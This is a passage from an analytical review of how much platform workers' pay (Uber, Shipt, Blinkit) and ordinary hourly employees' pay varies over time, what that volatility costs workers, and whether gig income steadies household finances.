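The 258 drivers are a small share of the roughly 100,000 who drive for Uber in the UK. All had signed up with a group that campaigns for drivers, and Binns and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more likely to have had problems with Uber. The sample had a similar mix of men and women to the wider trade but was slightly younger.

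The study also has no comparison group. Passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and drivers' behaviour all changed during the same two years, and the researchers say they cannot separate these from the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, utilisation or predictability. They are more confident about the varying take rate, which follows directly from the new system. A stronger design would compare cities that switched in February with cities that switched in the summer, but Uber has not published the dates.

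### Take rates in Colorado

American records support the finding that Uber's share varies widely, though they don't show a steady rise. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a website they built with a drivers' union in Colorado. Drivers linked their Uber accounts to it through a payroll-data company, which let the researchers see the passenger's price and the driver's pay for each ride. The published results cover 45 drivers and 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024.

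On an average ride, the passenger paid $24.71 and Uber took $7.44, or 30%. Its share peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, fell to about 24% by early 2024 and then began to rise. Uber brought upfront pricing to many American cities in early 2022, but the researchers could not test its effect because they could not date the change for each area.

The 30% average is not comparable with the Oxford mean of 25% for Britain, because the Colorado figures leave out rides on which Uber lost money. Such rides lowered the British mean. The researchers do not report how much leaving them out raises the Colorado average.

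Uber's average share of fares is also misleading for surge pricing. The average was 31% on surge rides and 30% overall, but the most common share was about 39% on surge rides and 27% on others. A driver who went out to catch a surge would often have received a smaller share of the higher fare.

Drivers who answered guessed that Uber kept 55% of their fares, but it actually kept 33%. This gap shows why drivers' estimates cannot replace pay records. The drivers thought 21% would be fair. The union's organisers found single rides on which Uber kept more than 80% of the fare more useful than the averages.

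### Two pay rules for the same grocery order

The clearest comparison comes from Shipt, an American grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target. Shipt used to pay workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the groceries. In 2020 it switched to an unpublished formula. For *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) worked with labour organisers to build a text-message service that let workers send in screenshots of their pay.

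Because the old rule was public, the researchers could calculate what each order would have paid under it. They treated any order that paid a different amount as belonging to the new system. After removing doubtful records, they had 5,271 orders from 140 workers. They then compared actual pay for the new-system orders with what the old rule would have paid. Each comparison involved the same groceries, customer and worker, so changes in demand could not explain the difference.

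Under the new formula, the average worker gained $0.57 per order, but between 41% and 42% of workers lost money. Half of those workers lost at least 10%. The same people lost money every week from August to October, whereas random variation would have given most of them some good weeks and some bad ones. The formula was a lasting pay cut for these workers. Calacci and Pentland could not determine why it affected them in particular, and the workers' home states did not explain it.

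*Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* reports that Shipt had said average base pay was consistent overall and slightly higher in some places. The study found that this was true of the average, but that the workers who complained of a pay cut were also right.

Pay varied about as much from order to order under the new formula as under the old one. The standard deviation rose from $4.80 to $5.15, but mean pay also rose, from $12.36 to $13.58, so the standard deviation was 39% of the mean before and 38% after. However, workers could no longer check their pay. Some moved to the new system as early as February and others only in October, and a few went back and forth between the two, without notice.

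The main weakness is that the workers volunteered, many of them through organisers who opposed the change, so the 41% figure may be too high for Shipt's whole workforce of about 200,000. The comparison also cannot show whether the new system changed how many orders each worker received. The hourly figures are rougher still because the researchers counted all the time between a worker's first and last delivery of the day, including any breaks. On that basis, 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips.

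### Delivery pay in Delhi and the United States

For *Forced Volatility* (2026), the most recent study of delivery pay, Sekharan, Kasliwal and colleagues tried to collect weekly pay records from the same riders over several months, which the other studies lack. They worked with a union in Delhi to follow riders for Blinkit, an Indian company that delivers groceries within minutes. But riders stopped replying, changed shifts or left the job, and on each visit the researchers met new people at the same warehouse. Instead, they ended up with 41 orders and 23 weekly records from whichever riders they could find.

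The average order paid 48 rupees, with a standard deviation of 23.5. Distance and time together explained 55% of the variation in pay between orders. Each extra kilometre added about 6.4 rupees, while extra minutes had no measurable effect. The researchers conclude that hidden factors determine much of the rest. Some of these may follow rules that riders can't see, since Blinkit changes its rates several times a day according to weather, order size and the number of riders available. The small sample of 41 orders also makes it hard to separate the effects of time and distance, because long trips take longer.

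Incentives made up 23.5% of weekly earnings on average. They averaged 828 rupees a week with a standard deviation of 819, but this spread mostly reflects differences between riders, including between part-timers and full-timers, so it doesn't show that a typical rider's incentives vary that much from week to week. The riders also made the complaint described in the previous section, that newcomers earn more, and said that pay declines with time. The Oxford records fit this complaint, since drivers who joined Uber after the switch were also better paid.

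American food couriers' pay also depends on customers' tips. *Pricing with Tips in Three-Sided Delivery Platforms* (2025) reproduces estimates by Jacobs and colleagues of couriers' average hourly earnings in 2022 after costs. In California, couriers earned $5.93 without tips and $13.62 with them. Outside California, they earned $0.48 without tips and $9.87 with them, so nearly all of their net earnings came from tips. These averages don't show how much one courier's tips vary from week to week.

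### City trip data

Chicago requires ride-hail companies to report every trip, and the city publishes the data without identifying drivers. Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, analysed trips from late 2018 to 2023. They had hundreds of millions of records, far more than any other study here, but the data do not include what drivers earned, so they used what passengers paid instead.

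Passengers' payments per hour of driving rose steeply from January 2021 to a peak that August, and declined from mid-2022. The gap between areas also widened. In 2019, trips in the city centre brought in 7% to 13% more per driving hour than trips in the cheapest area. By 2023, the gap between the centre and the poorly paid far south-west was 30% to 40%.

Uber's share of what passengers paid in Colorado changed so much from year to year that fares are a poor guide to drivers' pay. Fares in Chicago peaked in the same period as Uber's share in Colorado. If Uber's share moved similarly in Chicago, drivers' pay there rose less than fares in 2021 and fell less afterwards.

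The researchers wrote a program that combined individual trips into plausible working days for imaginary drivers. It assigned a trip to the same driver if it started within 15 minutes and one mile of the end of the last one. They ran the program on one week in August 2019 and one in August 2023, then grouped the imaginary drivers by where and when they worked. With 15 minutes of waiting allowed per trip, the top group in 2023 brought in $46.40 an hour and the bottom group, which worked mostly in the south of the city, brought in $26.76. This is useful evidence about how much location matters, but it can't be used to track any real driver's income over time, because the drivers are imaginary and all have the same waiting time.

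### What workers report

Surveys and interviews cover things that pay records leave out, such as costs and debts. They are weaker evidence on pay itself, because people who are struggling may be more willing to take part and memory is unreliable.

Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, interviewed 95 platform workers in 13 American states and surveyed 127 in Texas for *The Gig Trap* (2025). It did not choose the Texans at random and says the results do not generalise. According to its summary, *US major companies violate gig workers rights* (2025), the Texans received an average of $16.90 an hour including tips and spent nearly half of it on work expenses. The median was $5.12 after the group deducted both expenses and the value of benefits an employee would have received, so workers had more in hand than that figure suggests.

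Of the 127 workers, 95 had struggled to afford housing in the past year, and 44 could not have covered a $400 emergency. Forty had lost access to a platform at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform eventually cleared them, meaning they had gone without income from it because of a mistake. One Houston driver described making $20 in some hours and $2 in others.

JURIST's *Rights group urges binding gig worker protections in ILO platform labor treaty* (2026) reports that a later investigation by the group found low and unstable earnings in all nine countries it covered, including India, Mexico and the UK. Because these countries differ so much, unstable pay is unlikely to be peculiar to one company or legal system, though the finding doesn't show how much pay varies.

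The 11 accounts that Sharp collected in Britain describe how drivers respond to unpredictable pay. Khurram, an Uber driver in London, said he now worked twelve hours a day instead of ten to earn enough. If many drivers work longer to make up for low pay, weekly earnings will look steadier than hourly pay. Mehmet, who has driven for Uber for almost nine years, said trips that once paid £15 were now offered at £6 or £7.

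Mehmet also called his income "very unpredictable", but said he made about the same money whether his hours went up or down. He suspected that Uber was capping his pay. His weekly income may be steadier than it feels, or he may be remembering only some weeks. We would need his pay records to tell which. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Trades Union Congress report calls for ban on dynamic pricing* quotes Uber's response that drivers choose it for flexibility, good earnings and benefits.

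### Which studies follow one worker over time?

| Study | Evidence | Same workers over time? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues | Uber's files on 258 UK drivers | Yes, 114 drivers for two years | Change in average hourly pay, and gaps between drivers |
| Calacci and Pentland | Screenshots from 140 Shipt workers | Yes, for about three months | Weekly gap between new and old pay for the same orders |
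| Calacci and colleagues | Account data from 45 Colorado drivers | The records allow it, but the results pool drivers | Uber's share of fares |
| Sekharan and colleagues | 41 orders and 23 weekly records in Delhi | No | Spread between orders and between riders |
| Dang and colleagues | Chicago's public trip data | No, the drivers are simulated | Passengers' payments, by date and area |
| Human Rights Watch | Survey of 127 Texans and 95 interviews | No | Average pay after costs, and hardship |
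| Sharp | 11 interviews | Only from memory | Workers' experience of variable pay |

Only the Oxford and Shipt studies compare the same people's pay at different times, and both examine whether it settled higher or lower. None of the seven studies reports a median absolute monthly change or any similar measure of an individual worker's income volatility. The Oxford averages would not distinguish steady pay from pay that alternated like Worker B's in the first section.

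The Oxford files contain the data for such a measure, since they record each driver's payments and hours, in some cases for nearly a decade.

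## How much does pay vary in ordinary jobs, and what does that cost workers?

If researchers used Uber's files to measure how much each driver's pay changes from month to month, they would still need a figure for ordinary jobs to compare it with. Ganong and colleagues provide one for American employees, finding that most people's pay changes in most months, even when they stay in the same job at the same hourly wage.

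### What American payroll records show

The main data come from an unnamed payroll-processing company. From 2010 to 2023 it held records for 2 to 4 million workers at any one time, including their hours, wage rates, overtime and bonuses. The researchers analysed a random 1% of its clients, or 19,893 firms. Because most clients are small, and the median worker's employer has 19 staff, the researchers repeated the analysis with pay deposits into Chase bank accounts, whose holders include people at large firms. They found almost the same pattern.

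These estimates cover volatility only within continuing jobs. They leave out the first and last months of each job, because someone who starts work on the 20th would otherwise seem to get a large raise the next month. They also leave out job losses and moves between jobs, so they understate the total risk to workers' earnings.

| | Months with a change | Median absolute monthly change | Size of change reached in a quarter of months |
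|---|---|---|---|
| All workers' pay | 70% | 5% | 17% |
| Hourly workers' pay | 92% | 9% | 21% |
| Hourly workers' hours | 90% | 7% | 19% |
| Hourly workers' wage rate | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Salaried workers' pay | 35% | 0% | 6% |

Pay changed in 74% of months in the bank data, so the share is roughly three quarters in both sources. Hourly workers, who make up 60% of American employees, account for most of the changes. The median change is 9%, or $270 for someone earning $3,000 a month. Hourly workers' hours change nearly as much as their pay, while their wage rate rarely changes and almost never falls. Salaried workers' pay usually stays the same, and most of the exceptions are bonuses and other one-off payments.

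About half of the changes in hourly workers' pay are cuts. Ganong and colleagues also compared each month's pay with the median of the previous three months, so that one unusual month would not count twice. By this measure, hourly workers' pay was down by more than 10% in 15% of months. Many of these workers have little money saved. In 26% of months, hourly workers' pay changed by more than the typical balance in their current account, compared with 13% of months for salaried workers.

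A higher hourly wage brings only slightly steadier pay. The median change was 11% for the lowest-paid quarter of hourly workers and 7% for the highest-paid quarter. Moving from hourly pay to a salary makes a much bigger difference.

Payroll records leave out most platform workers, who are usually contractors, so these figures can serve as a baseline for comparison with them. A fair comparison would leave out the months in which drivers start, stop or earn nothing, as the payroll figures do. Even then, a larger median change in drivers' earnings would not necessarily mean a larger risk, because drivers choose their own hours.

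### Employers' choices and workers' choices

An hourly worker's pay can fall because the employer needs fewer hours or because the worker wants a week off. Ganong and colleagues first tested three explanations other than employers' month-to-month decisions:

- **Seasons.** Regular seasonal patterns explained only 3% to 13% of the variation in hourly workers' pay changes.
- **Unpaid leave.** In a national survey, full-time hourly workers reported taking unpaid leave equivalent to about 6.5 days a year. The researchers assumed that workers took it in the pay periods with the fewest hours, then added those hours back. This probably exaggerates the effect of leave, yet the median pay change for full-time hourly workers fell only from 6% to 5%.
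- **Childcare.** Men and women had similar volatility, whether or not they had children. Parents who swap shifts within a month would not show up in this test.

They then looked at employers with at least 20 hourly workers, where one person's illness should have little effect on total hours. Among staff who stayed from one month to the next, total hours changed by about 4% or more in half of all months. The researchers attribute these swings to changes in how much labour employers need.

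To estimate how much of each worker's volatility comes from swings in the firm's total hours, the researchers recalculated workers' hours as if that total had stayed constant. Suppose a firm has three workers whose monthly hours change by −6, +6 and +12, so the total rises by 12. The researchers assume that the two workers whose hours rose supplied the extra 12 hours in proportion to their own increases, or 4 and 8 hours. Without the firm's increase, the three changes would have been −6, +2 and +4, which add up to zero. Across all the firms, this adjustment cuts the median worker's volatility in hours from 8.4% to 3.5%.

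The result depends on how the firm's swing is divided among its workers. In the example, the researchers' rule halves the sum of the individual changes, ignoring direction, from 24 hours to 12. Dividing the extra 12 hours equally among the three workers would leave changes of −10, +2 and +8. Those add up to 20 hours, again ignoring direction, so the firm would seem to matter much less. The researchers reject equal sharing because workers' hours stay exactly the same in about 10% of months, while firms' total hours almost never do, so some workers must be unaffected by the firm's swings. Many rules between the two are still possible, and the researchers call their own a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

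Their comparison of people who changed employers does not need such a rule. If volatility came from employers rather than workers' own habits, it would change when workers moved. The researchers sorted firms into ten groups by the average volatility of their hourly workers' pay. Moving from the steadiest group to one in the middle raised a worker's median monthly pay change from 4.6% to 11.8%. That 7.2-point difference is about 60% of the typical worker's volatility in this analysis (11.9%). It reflects everything about the employer, including how managers draw up rotas.

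The researchers also used these moves to isolate the effect of swings in firms' total hours. They estimate that moving from a typical firm to one with constant total hours would cut a worker's pay volatility by 4.2 points, close to the fall in the paper exercise. Because the two results are similar, they attribute about half of a typical worker's volatility to firms' total hours. That share is rough, since 4.2 points is nearer a third of 11.9%.

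Comparing movers also assumes that people don't change how they want to work when they change employer. A student who leaves a regular job for café shifts that fit around lectures would make the café seem to cause more pay volatility than it does. Workers' volatility was steady before they moved and jumped when they moved. This makes a gradual change in their habits unlikely but can't rule out a change that came with the move.

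Managers cannot always prevent the swings that come from the firm. Ganong and colleagues give the example of a caterer who may not have enough work to offer because orders for the coming month are unusually low.

### How much would workers pay for stability?

Ganong and colleagues estimate that a typical hourly worker would give up 4% to 11% of their income to have pay as stable as a typical salaried worker's. On $40,000 a year, that is $1,600 to $4,400. They get this range from two separate methods, one based on spending and the other on quitting.

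The spending estimates use Chase customers' payments for everyday goods and services, such as groceries, fuel and utilities. People with more volatile pay also had more volatile spending, but pay may not be the cause, since someone whose car breaks down might work extra hours to pay for the repair. The researchers therefore used the average pay volatility at each worker's firm instead of the worker's own. By that measure, spending volatility was 2.4 points higher for each 10-point increase in pay volatility. The increase was 1.5 points when they followed people who changed employers, and 1.2 points when they compared the two halves of a single job. The link was stronger for people with little money in the bank and absent for salaried workers.

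To turn this into a price, they use a formula from the economist Robert Lucas:

share of income a worker would give up = ½ × γ × variance that unstable pay adds to spending

Here γ measures how much people dislike risk. The researchers set it at 2, a common choice in studies of recessions, which gives spending estimates of 3.8% to 7.3% of income.

Most of that cost depends on how much spending varies for other reasons. The lowest estimate works as follows:

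1. The median hourly worker's pay changes have a variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of about 22%.
2. About 12% of that passes through to spending and adds 2.8 points to its standard deviation.
3. The published estimates imply that the standard deviation of spending would be about 67% even if pay were steady, so unstable pay raises it to nearly 70%.
4. This increases the variance by 0.038, and with γ at 2 the cost is 3.8% of income.

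If spending were otherwise perfectly steady, the same 2.8 points would cost less than 0.1% of income. The estimated cost of unstable pay is high because the formula counts every swing in spending as a loss, including months with a holiday or an annual insurance bill, and unstable pay adds to these already large swings. The researchers got nearly identical results when they used variances throughout, so the conversion between measures does not explain the high estimate. It is less clear whether uneven spending over a few weeks harms people, and the researchers acknowledge that it may matter less than uneven spending over a quarter.

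The estimates based on quitting avoid this problem. Hourly workers with typical pay volatility leave their jobs at a 38% higher rate than those with constant pay. The gap is 43% when volatility is averaged across the firm and the comparison adjusts for the firm's wages, hours and industry and the worker's age and gender. Removing the volatility would therefore cut the rate of leaving by about 30%. Earlier research suggests that each 1% rise in wages cuts that rate by about 3%, so a 10% raise would have about the same effect as steady pay.

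Salaried staff at the same firms have the same managers and workplace but much steadier pay. They were also more likely to leave firms where hourly pay was volatile, but the effect on hourly workers was almost three times as large. If poor management explains all of the effect on salaried staff, it may also explain about a third of the effect on hourly workers.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how far the estimates can move:

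| Estimate | Published figure | Changed assumption | New figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, within one job | 3.8% | γ of 1 instead of 2 | 1.9% |
| Spending, across workers | 7.3% | γ of 1 instead of 2 | 3.7% |
| Quitting, with controls | 10.0% | Each 1% of wages changes leaving by 6%, not 3% | 5.0% |
| Quitting, with controls | 10.0% | Each 1% of wages changes leaving by 2.2%, not 3% | 13.9% |

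The evidence that unstable pay harms hourly workers is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the cost. Both estimation methods also apply the effect of volatility caused by employers to all of a worker's volatility, which overstates the cost if the worker chose to work less in some months.

Variable pay also costs low earners a larger share of their income. By the spending method, a worker near the bottom of the income distribution would give up about 7% of income for steady pay, compared with about 2% for one near the top. Comparing their wages alone therefore understates the gap between them.

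### Britain and Denmark

British and Danish pay seems steadier than American pay, although the studies measure it differently. *Unstable Pay* (Brewer, Cominetti and Jenkins, 2025) uses payslips that employers sent to the tax authority for more than 250,000 people between April 2014 and March 2019. When people were paid in two consecutive months, their pay was essentially unchanged 43% of the time, compared with 30% in the American payroll data. Part of the gap arises because the British study counts changes of less than half a percent as zero. But its data don't identify employers, so it also includes people who changed jobs, which makes British pay look less steady.

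The average British change of 15% is not comparable with the American median of 5%, because a few very large changes can raise an average much more than a median. The share of months with large changes gives a better comparison. British pay changed by more than 10% in 28% of months, while American pay changed by at least 17% in a quarter of months.

Brewer and colleagues also classified each worker's pay over the whole year as "erratic" if at least four months differed from the worker's own monthly average by 25% or more, and "stable" if every month was within 10% of it. Among people employed all year, 14% had erratic pay and 26% had stable pay. The erratic share was 30% in the lowest-paid tenth, 18% in the highest-paid tenth, where bonuses are common, and 27% in hospitality. Worker B in the first section, whose pay alternates between $2,000 and $4,000, would count as erratic. Worker C, whose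 pay drops by a third and stays down, would not, because every month is within 20% of C's average for the year.

An earlier study of British bank data also linked low earnings to unstable pay. In 2016–17, more than four in five people earning around £10,000 had volatile pay, compared with two in three earning around £35,000, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Three in four workers with steady jobs experience irregular pay*. A quarter of the higher-paid group had pay that only went up.

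*High Frequency Income Dynamics* (Druedahl, Graber and Jørgensen, 2021) used monthly employer reports to follow about 400,000 men in Denmark from 2011 to 2018. Their pay stayed the same in about half of months. The sample included only men aged 35 to 60 with strong ties to the labour market, and the researchers left out half of the calendar months when calculating monthly changes because seasonal payments distorted them. Both choices make Danish pay look steadier than it would across the whole workforce and the whole year.

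Druedahl and colleagues also show that the usual income model, in which income changes every month, fits these men badly. In the model that fits best, small lasting changes occur in about 15% of months, large temporary changes in about 7% of months, and large persistent changes about once a decade. Most falls in pay follow an earlier rise, as when a worker gets a bonus one month and normal pay the next.

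Ganong and colleagues suggest that Danish pay changes less often because fewer Danes work for an hourly wage. If so, the volatility of workers' pay depends on how employers pay them as well as on how much demand fluctuates. Danish restaurants presumably have quiet months too, but an employer who pays monthly salaries absorbs more of the loss than one who pays by the hour.

### Unstable schedules

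Pay records show how many hours someone worked but not when they were told their shifts. In a 2017 British survey that Brewer and colleagues cite, 7% of employees said they were very anxious about unexpected changes to their hours. The figure was 11% in the lowest-paid fifth and 3% in the highest-paid fifth.

Studies of American workers link unstable schedules to several kinds of harm. In research that Ganong and colleagues review, Schneider and Harknett found that hourly retail workers with unstable schedules had more psychological distress, slept worse and were less happy. Lambert, Henly and Kim found that hourly workers whose weekly hours varied more felt less financially secure. These are correlations, and people who are already struggling may end up in jobs with the worst schedules. Studies of retail and home health care give stronger evidence of cause and effect, and both found that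 volatility makes workers more likely to quit.

Volatile hours may also be linked to lower pay later. In *Labor Market Volatility and Worker Financial Wellbeing*, Cai (2024) followed hourly workers over four-month periods in a national survey between 2005 and 2022. The third whose hours varied most later earned less than similar workers with steadier hours, mainly in low-wage service and health care support jobs. The gap was larger for women of colour, even after accounting for their average hours. The study cannot show that volatile hours caused the lower earnings, since employers may give the least regular shifts to their lowest-paid workers.

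Schneider and Harknett's survey suggests that workers may mind unpredictable shifts more than unpredictable pay. If so, an employer who evened out pay cheques but kept changing the rota would solve only part of the problem. Estimates based on quitting cover both problems, while those based on spending cover only pay, which may help explain why the quitting estimates are higher.

### Is pay software spreading to ordinary jobs?

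Software can affect an employee's pay without setting a wage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* describes how employers build rules into their scheduling, timekeeping and payroll systems. A rule might automatically deduct break time, edit a recorded clock-in time or determine who qualifies for a payment. An employee could lose pay this way even if their wage rate stayed the same, and payroll records would show only fewer paid hours.

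Equitable Growth's review of 500 sellers, introduced in the first section, is the widest search for such products in ordinary workplaces. In it, Veena Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón judged that 20 of the 500 were at high risk of enabling surveillance pay, another name for algorithmic wage discrimination. Five of the 20 sell mainly to customer service employers, four to health care, one to delivery firms and one to manufacturers. The other nine sell across several industries.

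Sixteen of the 20 connect their products to employers' payroll or human resources systems, and some of the products can adjust pay in real time. Most don't show workers the data or reasoning behind a pay calculation. Employers outside platform work can therefore already buy software that ties pay to continuous monitoring.

Dubal and Negrón distinguish products that set pay structures, such as bands and bonus tiers, from products that calculate an individual's pay from performance, behaviour or market conditions. They expect pay structures to cause less day-to-day variation, though they think the structures may hold wages down. Counting both types of product as a sign of rising volatility would therefore overstate the problem.

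A review of sellers is weak evidence of how widely employers use these tools to set pay. The 20 sellers are 4% of the companies reviewed, but one may have thousands of customers and another only a few. Dubal and Negrón name some large customers, including Intuit, Colgate-Palmolive and Freddie Mac, but a company that buys a tool with pay features may use it only to coach staff or monitor calls. In several cases, Dubal and Negrón infer how a product is used from its features, and they hedge with words such as "likely" and "suspect". They also have no pay records from these employers, so they cannot say whether anyone's wages fell or became less steady.

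Existing pay data can't settle the question either. Brewer and colleagues found little trend in monthly volatility in Britain, but their data end in 2019. Ganong and colleagues have American records up to 2023, but their main results pool all the years.

Scheduling software could plausibly make pay more or less volatile. An employer could use better forecasts of customer demand to cut shifts on quiet days, making hours less steady, or to plan rotas further ahead and share hours more evenly.

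Researchers could find out which happens by comparing the same workers' pay before and after their employer adopted a system, but they would need to know the adoption date. Witnesses at a hearing described in a New York State Senate report (2026) said employers were not telling workers or unions when they introduced AI tools or what data the tools collected. The Communications Workers of America, a union, has begun sending employers formal requests for this information.

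## Does platform income steady household income or unsettle it?

A driver's earnings can vary widely from week to week while the household's income stays fairly steady, because most platform workers in the United States also have a wage job. Platform work can steady household income if people drive or deliver more when their other pay falls. But it can also unsettle a household that comes to rely on these unpredictable earnings for rent or car payments.

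### A household with a wage and a platform income

Suppose one person in a couple works at a hotel and the other drives for a ride-hail app, in a town where busy and quiet months alternate. When the driver works, they earn an average of $450 a month after costs. The last column gives the symmetric change in the couple's income from one month to the next.

| Situation | Busy month (wage + driving) | Quiet month (wage + driving) | Monthly change |
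|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wage, no driving | $2,700 + $0 = $2,700 | $2,700 + $0 = $2,700 | 0% |
| Steady wage, driving income falls in quiet months | $2,700 + $700 = $3,400 | $2,700 + $200 = $2,900 | 16% |
| Wage falls in quiet months, no driving | $3,000 + $0 = $3,000 | $2,400 + $0 = $2,400 | 22% |
| Wage falls in quiet months, driving income rises | $3,000 + $200 = $3,200 | $2,400 + $700 = $3,100 | 3% |
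| Wage and driving income both fall in quiet months | $3,000 + $700 = $3,700 | $2,400 + $200 = $2,600 | 35% |

If the wage is steady, any variation in driving income makes the household's income more volatile. If the hotel cuts hours in quiet months, extra driving in those months almost removes the volatility. But if riders are scarce in those months too, both incomes fall together and the household's income is more volatile than it would be without any driving.

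The general rule is

variance of total income = variance of wage + variance of platform income + 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive when the two incomes rise and fall together, and negative when one rises as the other falls. Platform income lowers the total variance only if the covariance is negative and its size is more than half the variance of platform income. In the example, the varying wage has a variance of 90,000 and the driving income has a variance of 62,500. When driving fills the gap, the covariance is −75,000 and the total variance is 2,500. When both incomes fall together, the covariance is +75,000 and the total variance is 302,500.

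Higher volatility does not necessarily leave the couple worse off. In a quiet month, when both incomes fall, they still have $2,600, which is $200 more than they would have without the driving. They run into trouble if they treat their average income of $3,150 as secure and sign a lease they can't afford on $2,600.

### How much income do platforms supply?

American tax records give the widest count of platform workers, because companies must report many of their payments to contractors. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023* (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) tracks payments from more than 90 labour platforms. About 5.6 million people received a tax form from one of them in 2023, roughly three times as many as in 2019. Before the pandemic, about 85% of platform workers supplemented a main job that paid a wage. Most people who drive or deliver gross less than $20,000 a year from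 platforms, and nearly all the growth since 2019 has been in this group.

The records miss some of the lowest earners. Starting in 2017, several large platforms stopped reporting payments to workers who received less than $20,000, which left out nearly a million people a year. As a result, the records probably overstate what a typical driver receives.

Annual records can also make people look less dependent on platforms than they are in the months they work for them. The JPMorgan Chase Institute (2018) searched 39 million Chase current accounts for payments from 128 platforms. In January 2018, platforms supplied 54% of take-home income for families who received any platform money that month. For families who had received some at any point in the previous year, the share was 20%. These figures include people who sold goods or rented out homes online. Among people who earned money from transport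 platforms, 58% did so in three or fewer months of the year.

Someone who drives full time for two months between jobs counts as supplementing a wage in the tax records, but may depend entirely on the platform during that time. In September 2015, a quarter of people with earnings from labour platforms got more than 75% of that month's income from them, according to the JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Paychecks, Paydays, and the Online Platform Economy* (2016).

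### What happens before people start

Many people turn to platforms after their finances have worsened. Diana Farrell, Fiona Greig and Amar Hamoudi followed about 460,000 families who received their first platform payment in 2016 or 2017 (*Bridging the Gap*, JPMorgan Chase Institute, 2019). The families' average wages and bank balances were flat until about ten weeks before they joined, then both fell by almost 10%. Wages fell largely because people had lost or left a job, rather than because they were earning less in the same one. The fall was sharpest among families who joined transport platforms, while wages hardly changed among those who began selling goods or renting out property.

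Koustas (2018), in *Essays on Consumption and Labor Supply*, found the same pattern in bank and credit card records from a personal finance app. About 20,000 of the app's users had started platform work, mostly for Uber or Lyft. Their other income began to fall about 12 weeks before their first platform pay. Their bank balances, minus credit card debt, were more than $600 lower just before they started than they had been over three months earlier.

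Some of these people may have run down their savings on purpose as they prepared to leave a job and start driving. Even so, the pattern makes simple comparisons misleading. Drivers have less money and less stable finances than other people partly because people who were already in that position are more likely to become drivers.

Few people who lose a job start driving, however. The JPMorgan Chase Institute also identified about 171,000 families who received a first unemployment insurance payment after a job loss. The share with income from transport platforms rose from 0.43% to 0.74% in the ten weeks before that payment. This 72% increase amounts to only about 530 more families. The share fell when families started new jobs. A tax refund, worth six weeks' take-home pay on average, hardly affected whether people drove.

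### Does platform pay fill the gap?

The 2016 JPMorgan Chase Institute study compared months when people earned money from labour platforms with months when the same group did not. In months with platform earnings, income from other sources averaged $3,106, 14% less than the $3,628 in the other months. Platform earnings averaged $533, which brought total income to $3,639, almost exactly the same as in months without them.

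These averages fit the idea that platform work fills gaps, but they don't prove it, because some people may have cut their other work to drive. They also don't show how much any one person's income varied. If two people had gaps of $200 and $800 and each earned $500 from driving, their earnings would match the gaps on average, but one person would be $300 ahead and the other $300 short.

Koustas tested the effect on households more directly. Across all drivers in his sample, driving replaced about 73% of the fall in main-job pay. He subtracted petrol and repairs but not the car's loss of value, so the true share is lower. He then compared 2,217 drivers who had kept a main job that paid every two weeks with about 65,000 people who worked for the same employers. He measured how much each household's spending changed when its main pay changed.

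In the simplest comparison, when drivers' main pay fell by 10%, their spending fell by 3.4% before they started driving and by 2.7% afterwards, a reduction of about a fifth. The preferred estimate is a reduction of 82%, which would leave a fall in spending of less than 1%. It uses the dates on which Uber arrived in different cities instead of the date on which each person started driving. People tend to start when they are in trouble, which could hide some of the benefit in the simpler comparison. The larger estimate assumes that nothing else affecting household spending changed in those cities when Uber arrived.

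The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its pattern supports the gap-filling explanation. Spending became less sensitive to falls in pay from the main job but no less sensitive to rises, as we would expect if people drive after a low pay cheque and stay at home after a high one. Using a model of saving and working decisions, Koustas estimated that households would pay about $1,800 a year for access to a flexible second job.

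Driving also seems to help some people who have lost their main job. *Gig-Labor*, by Fos, Nickerson and co-authors, matches unemployment insurance records with credit files. Uber doesn't accept cars above a certain age, so the paper compares laid-off workers whose cars qualified with those whose cars were too old, before and after Uber reached their city. The data cover about a quarter of American job separations from 2011 to 2017, according to the Foster School of Business' *When the Gig Economy Becomes a Safety Net*. Workers with access to Uber had about $689 less debt, were 3.3% less likely to collect unemployment insurance and fell behind on payments 4.9% less often.

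These are averages for everyone who could have driven, including the many who never did, so the effect on those who drove was probably larger. The finding on unemployment insurance also suggests that *Bridging the Gap* missed some people. It identified job losses by insurance payments, so its 171,000 families would not include anyone who drove instead of claiming.

None of these studies has data from after March 2018, so they mostly describe drivers whose pay followed a published formula. Repeating them with bank records would now be difficult. Garin and colleagues cite research suggesting that up to 70% of drivers may use debit cards provided by the platforms, and pay on those cards would not appear in a bank account. A researcher using only bank records would see wages fall and miss the driving income that replaced them.

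### When many people need extra work at once

Driving works best as a safety net when only a few people need it at once. If one factory in a large city closes, its workers can join thousands of existing drivers without much effect on waiting times. If employers across the city cut jobs, many more people would want to drive and fewer could afford rides. Drivers would spend more of their time without passengers and need longer hours to replace the same lost wage. Farrell, Greig and Hamoudi thought that transport platforms could absorb more drivers, but warned that a significant fall in demand for labour could test that capacity.

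The pandemic provides a partial test of whether platform work steadies household income. Garin and colleagues found that the number of platform workers rose by about 1.2 million in 2020 and another 1.9 million in 2021. Employees from industries with more unemployment insurance claims were more likely to start platform work. Many people therefore turned to platforms during the crisis, even though emergency benefits were generous.

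But the pandemic also increased demand for delivery work, because households ordered more food and groceries. The number of ride-hail drivers in Chicago fell by about 60% in 2020, but ride-hail drivers could switch to delivery. In an ordinary recession, people might cut back on both taxis and takeaways. The pandemic is good evidence that people turn to platforms when they lose income, but weaker evidence that platforms would have enough work for them in the next recession.

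### When the household comes to rely on the money

The JPMorgan Chase Institute found that average monthly earnings from transport platforms fell by 53% between 2013 and 2017 among people active in a given month. The data came from bank deposits, which don't show hours worked, so the researchers could not tell whether hourly pay had fallen or people were driving less. The number of drivers also grew quickly over this period, and an influx of casual drivers would have lowered the average even if nobody's hourly pay had changed.

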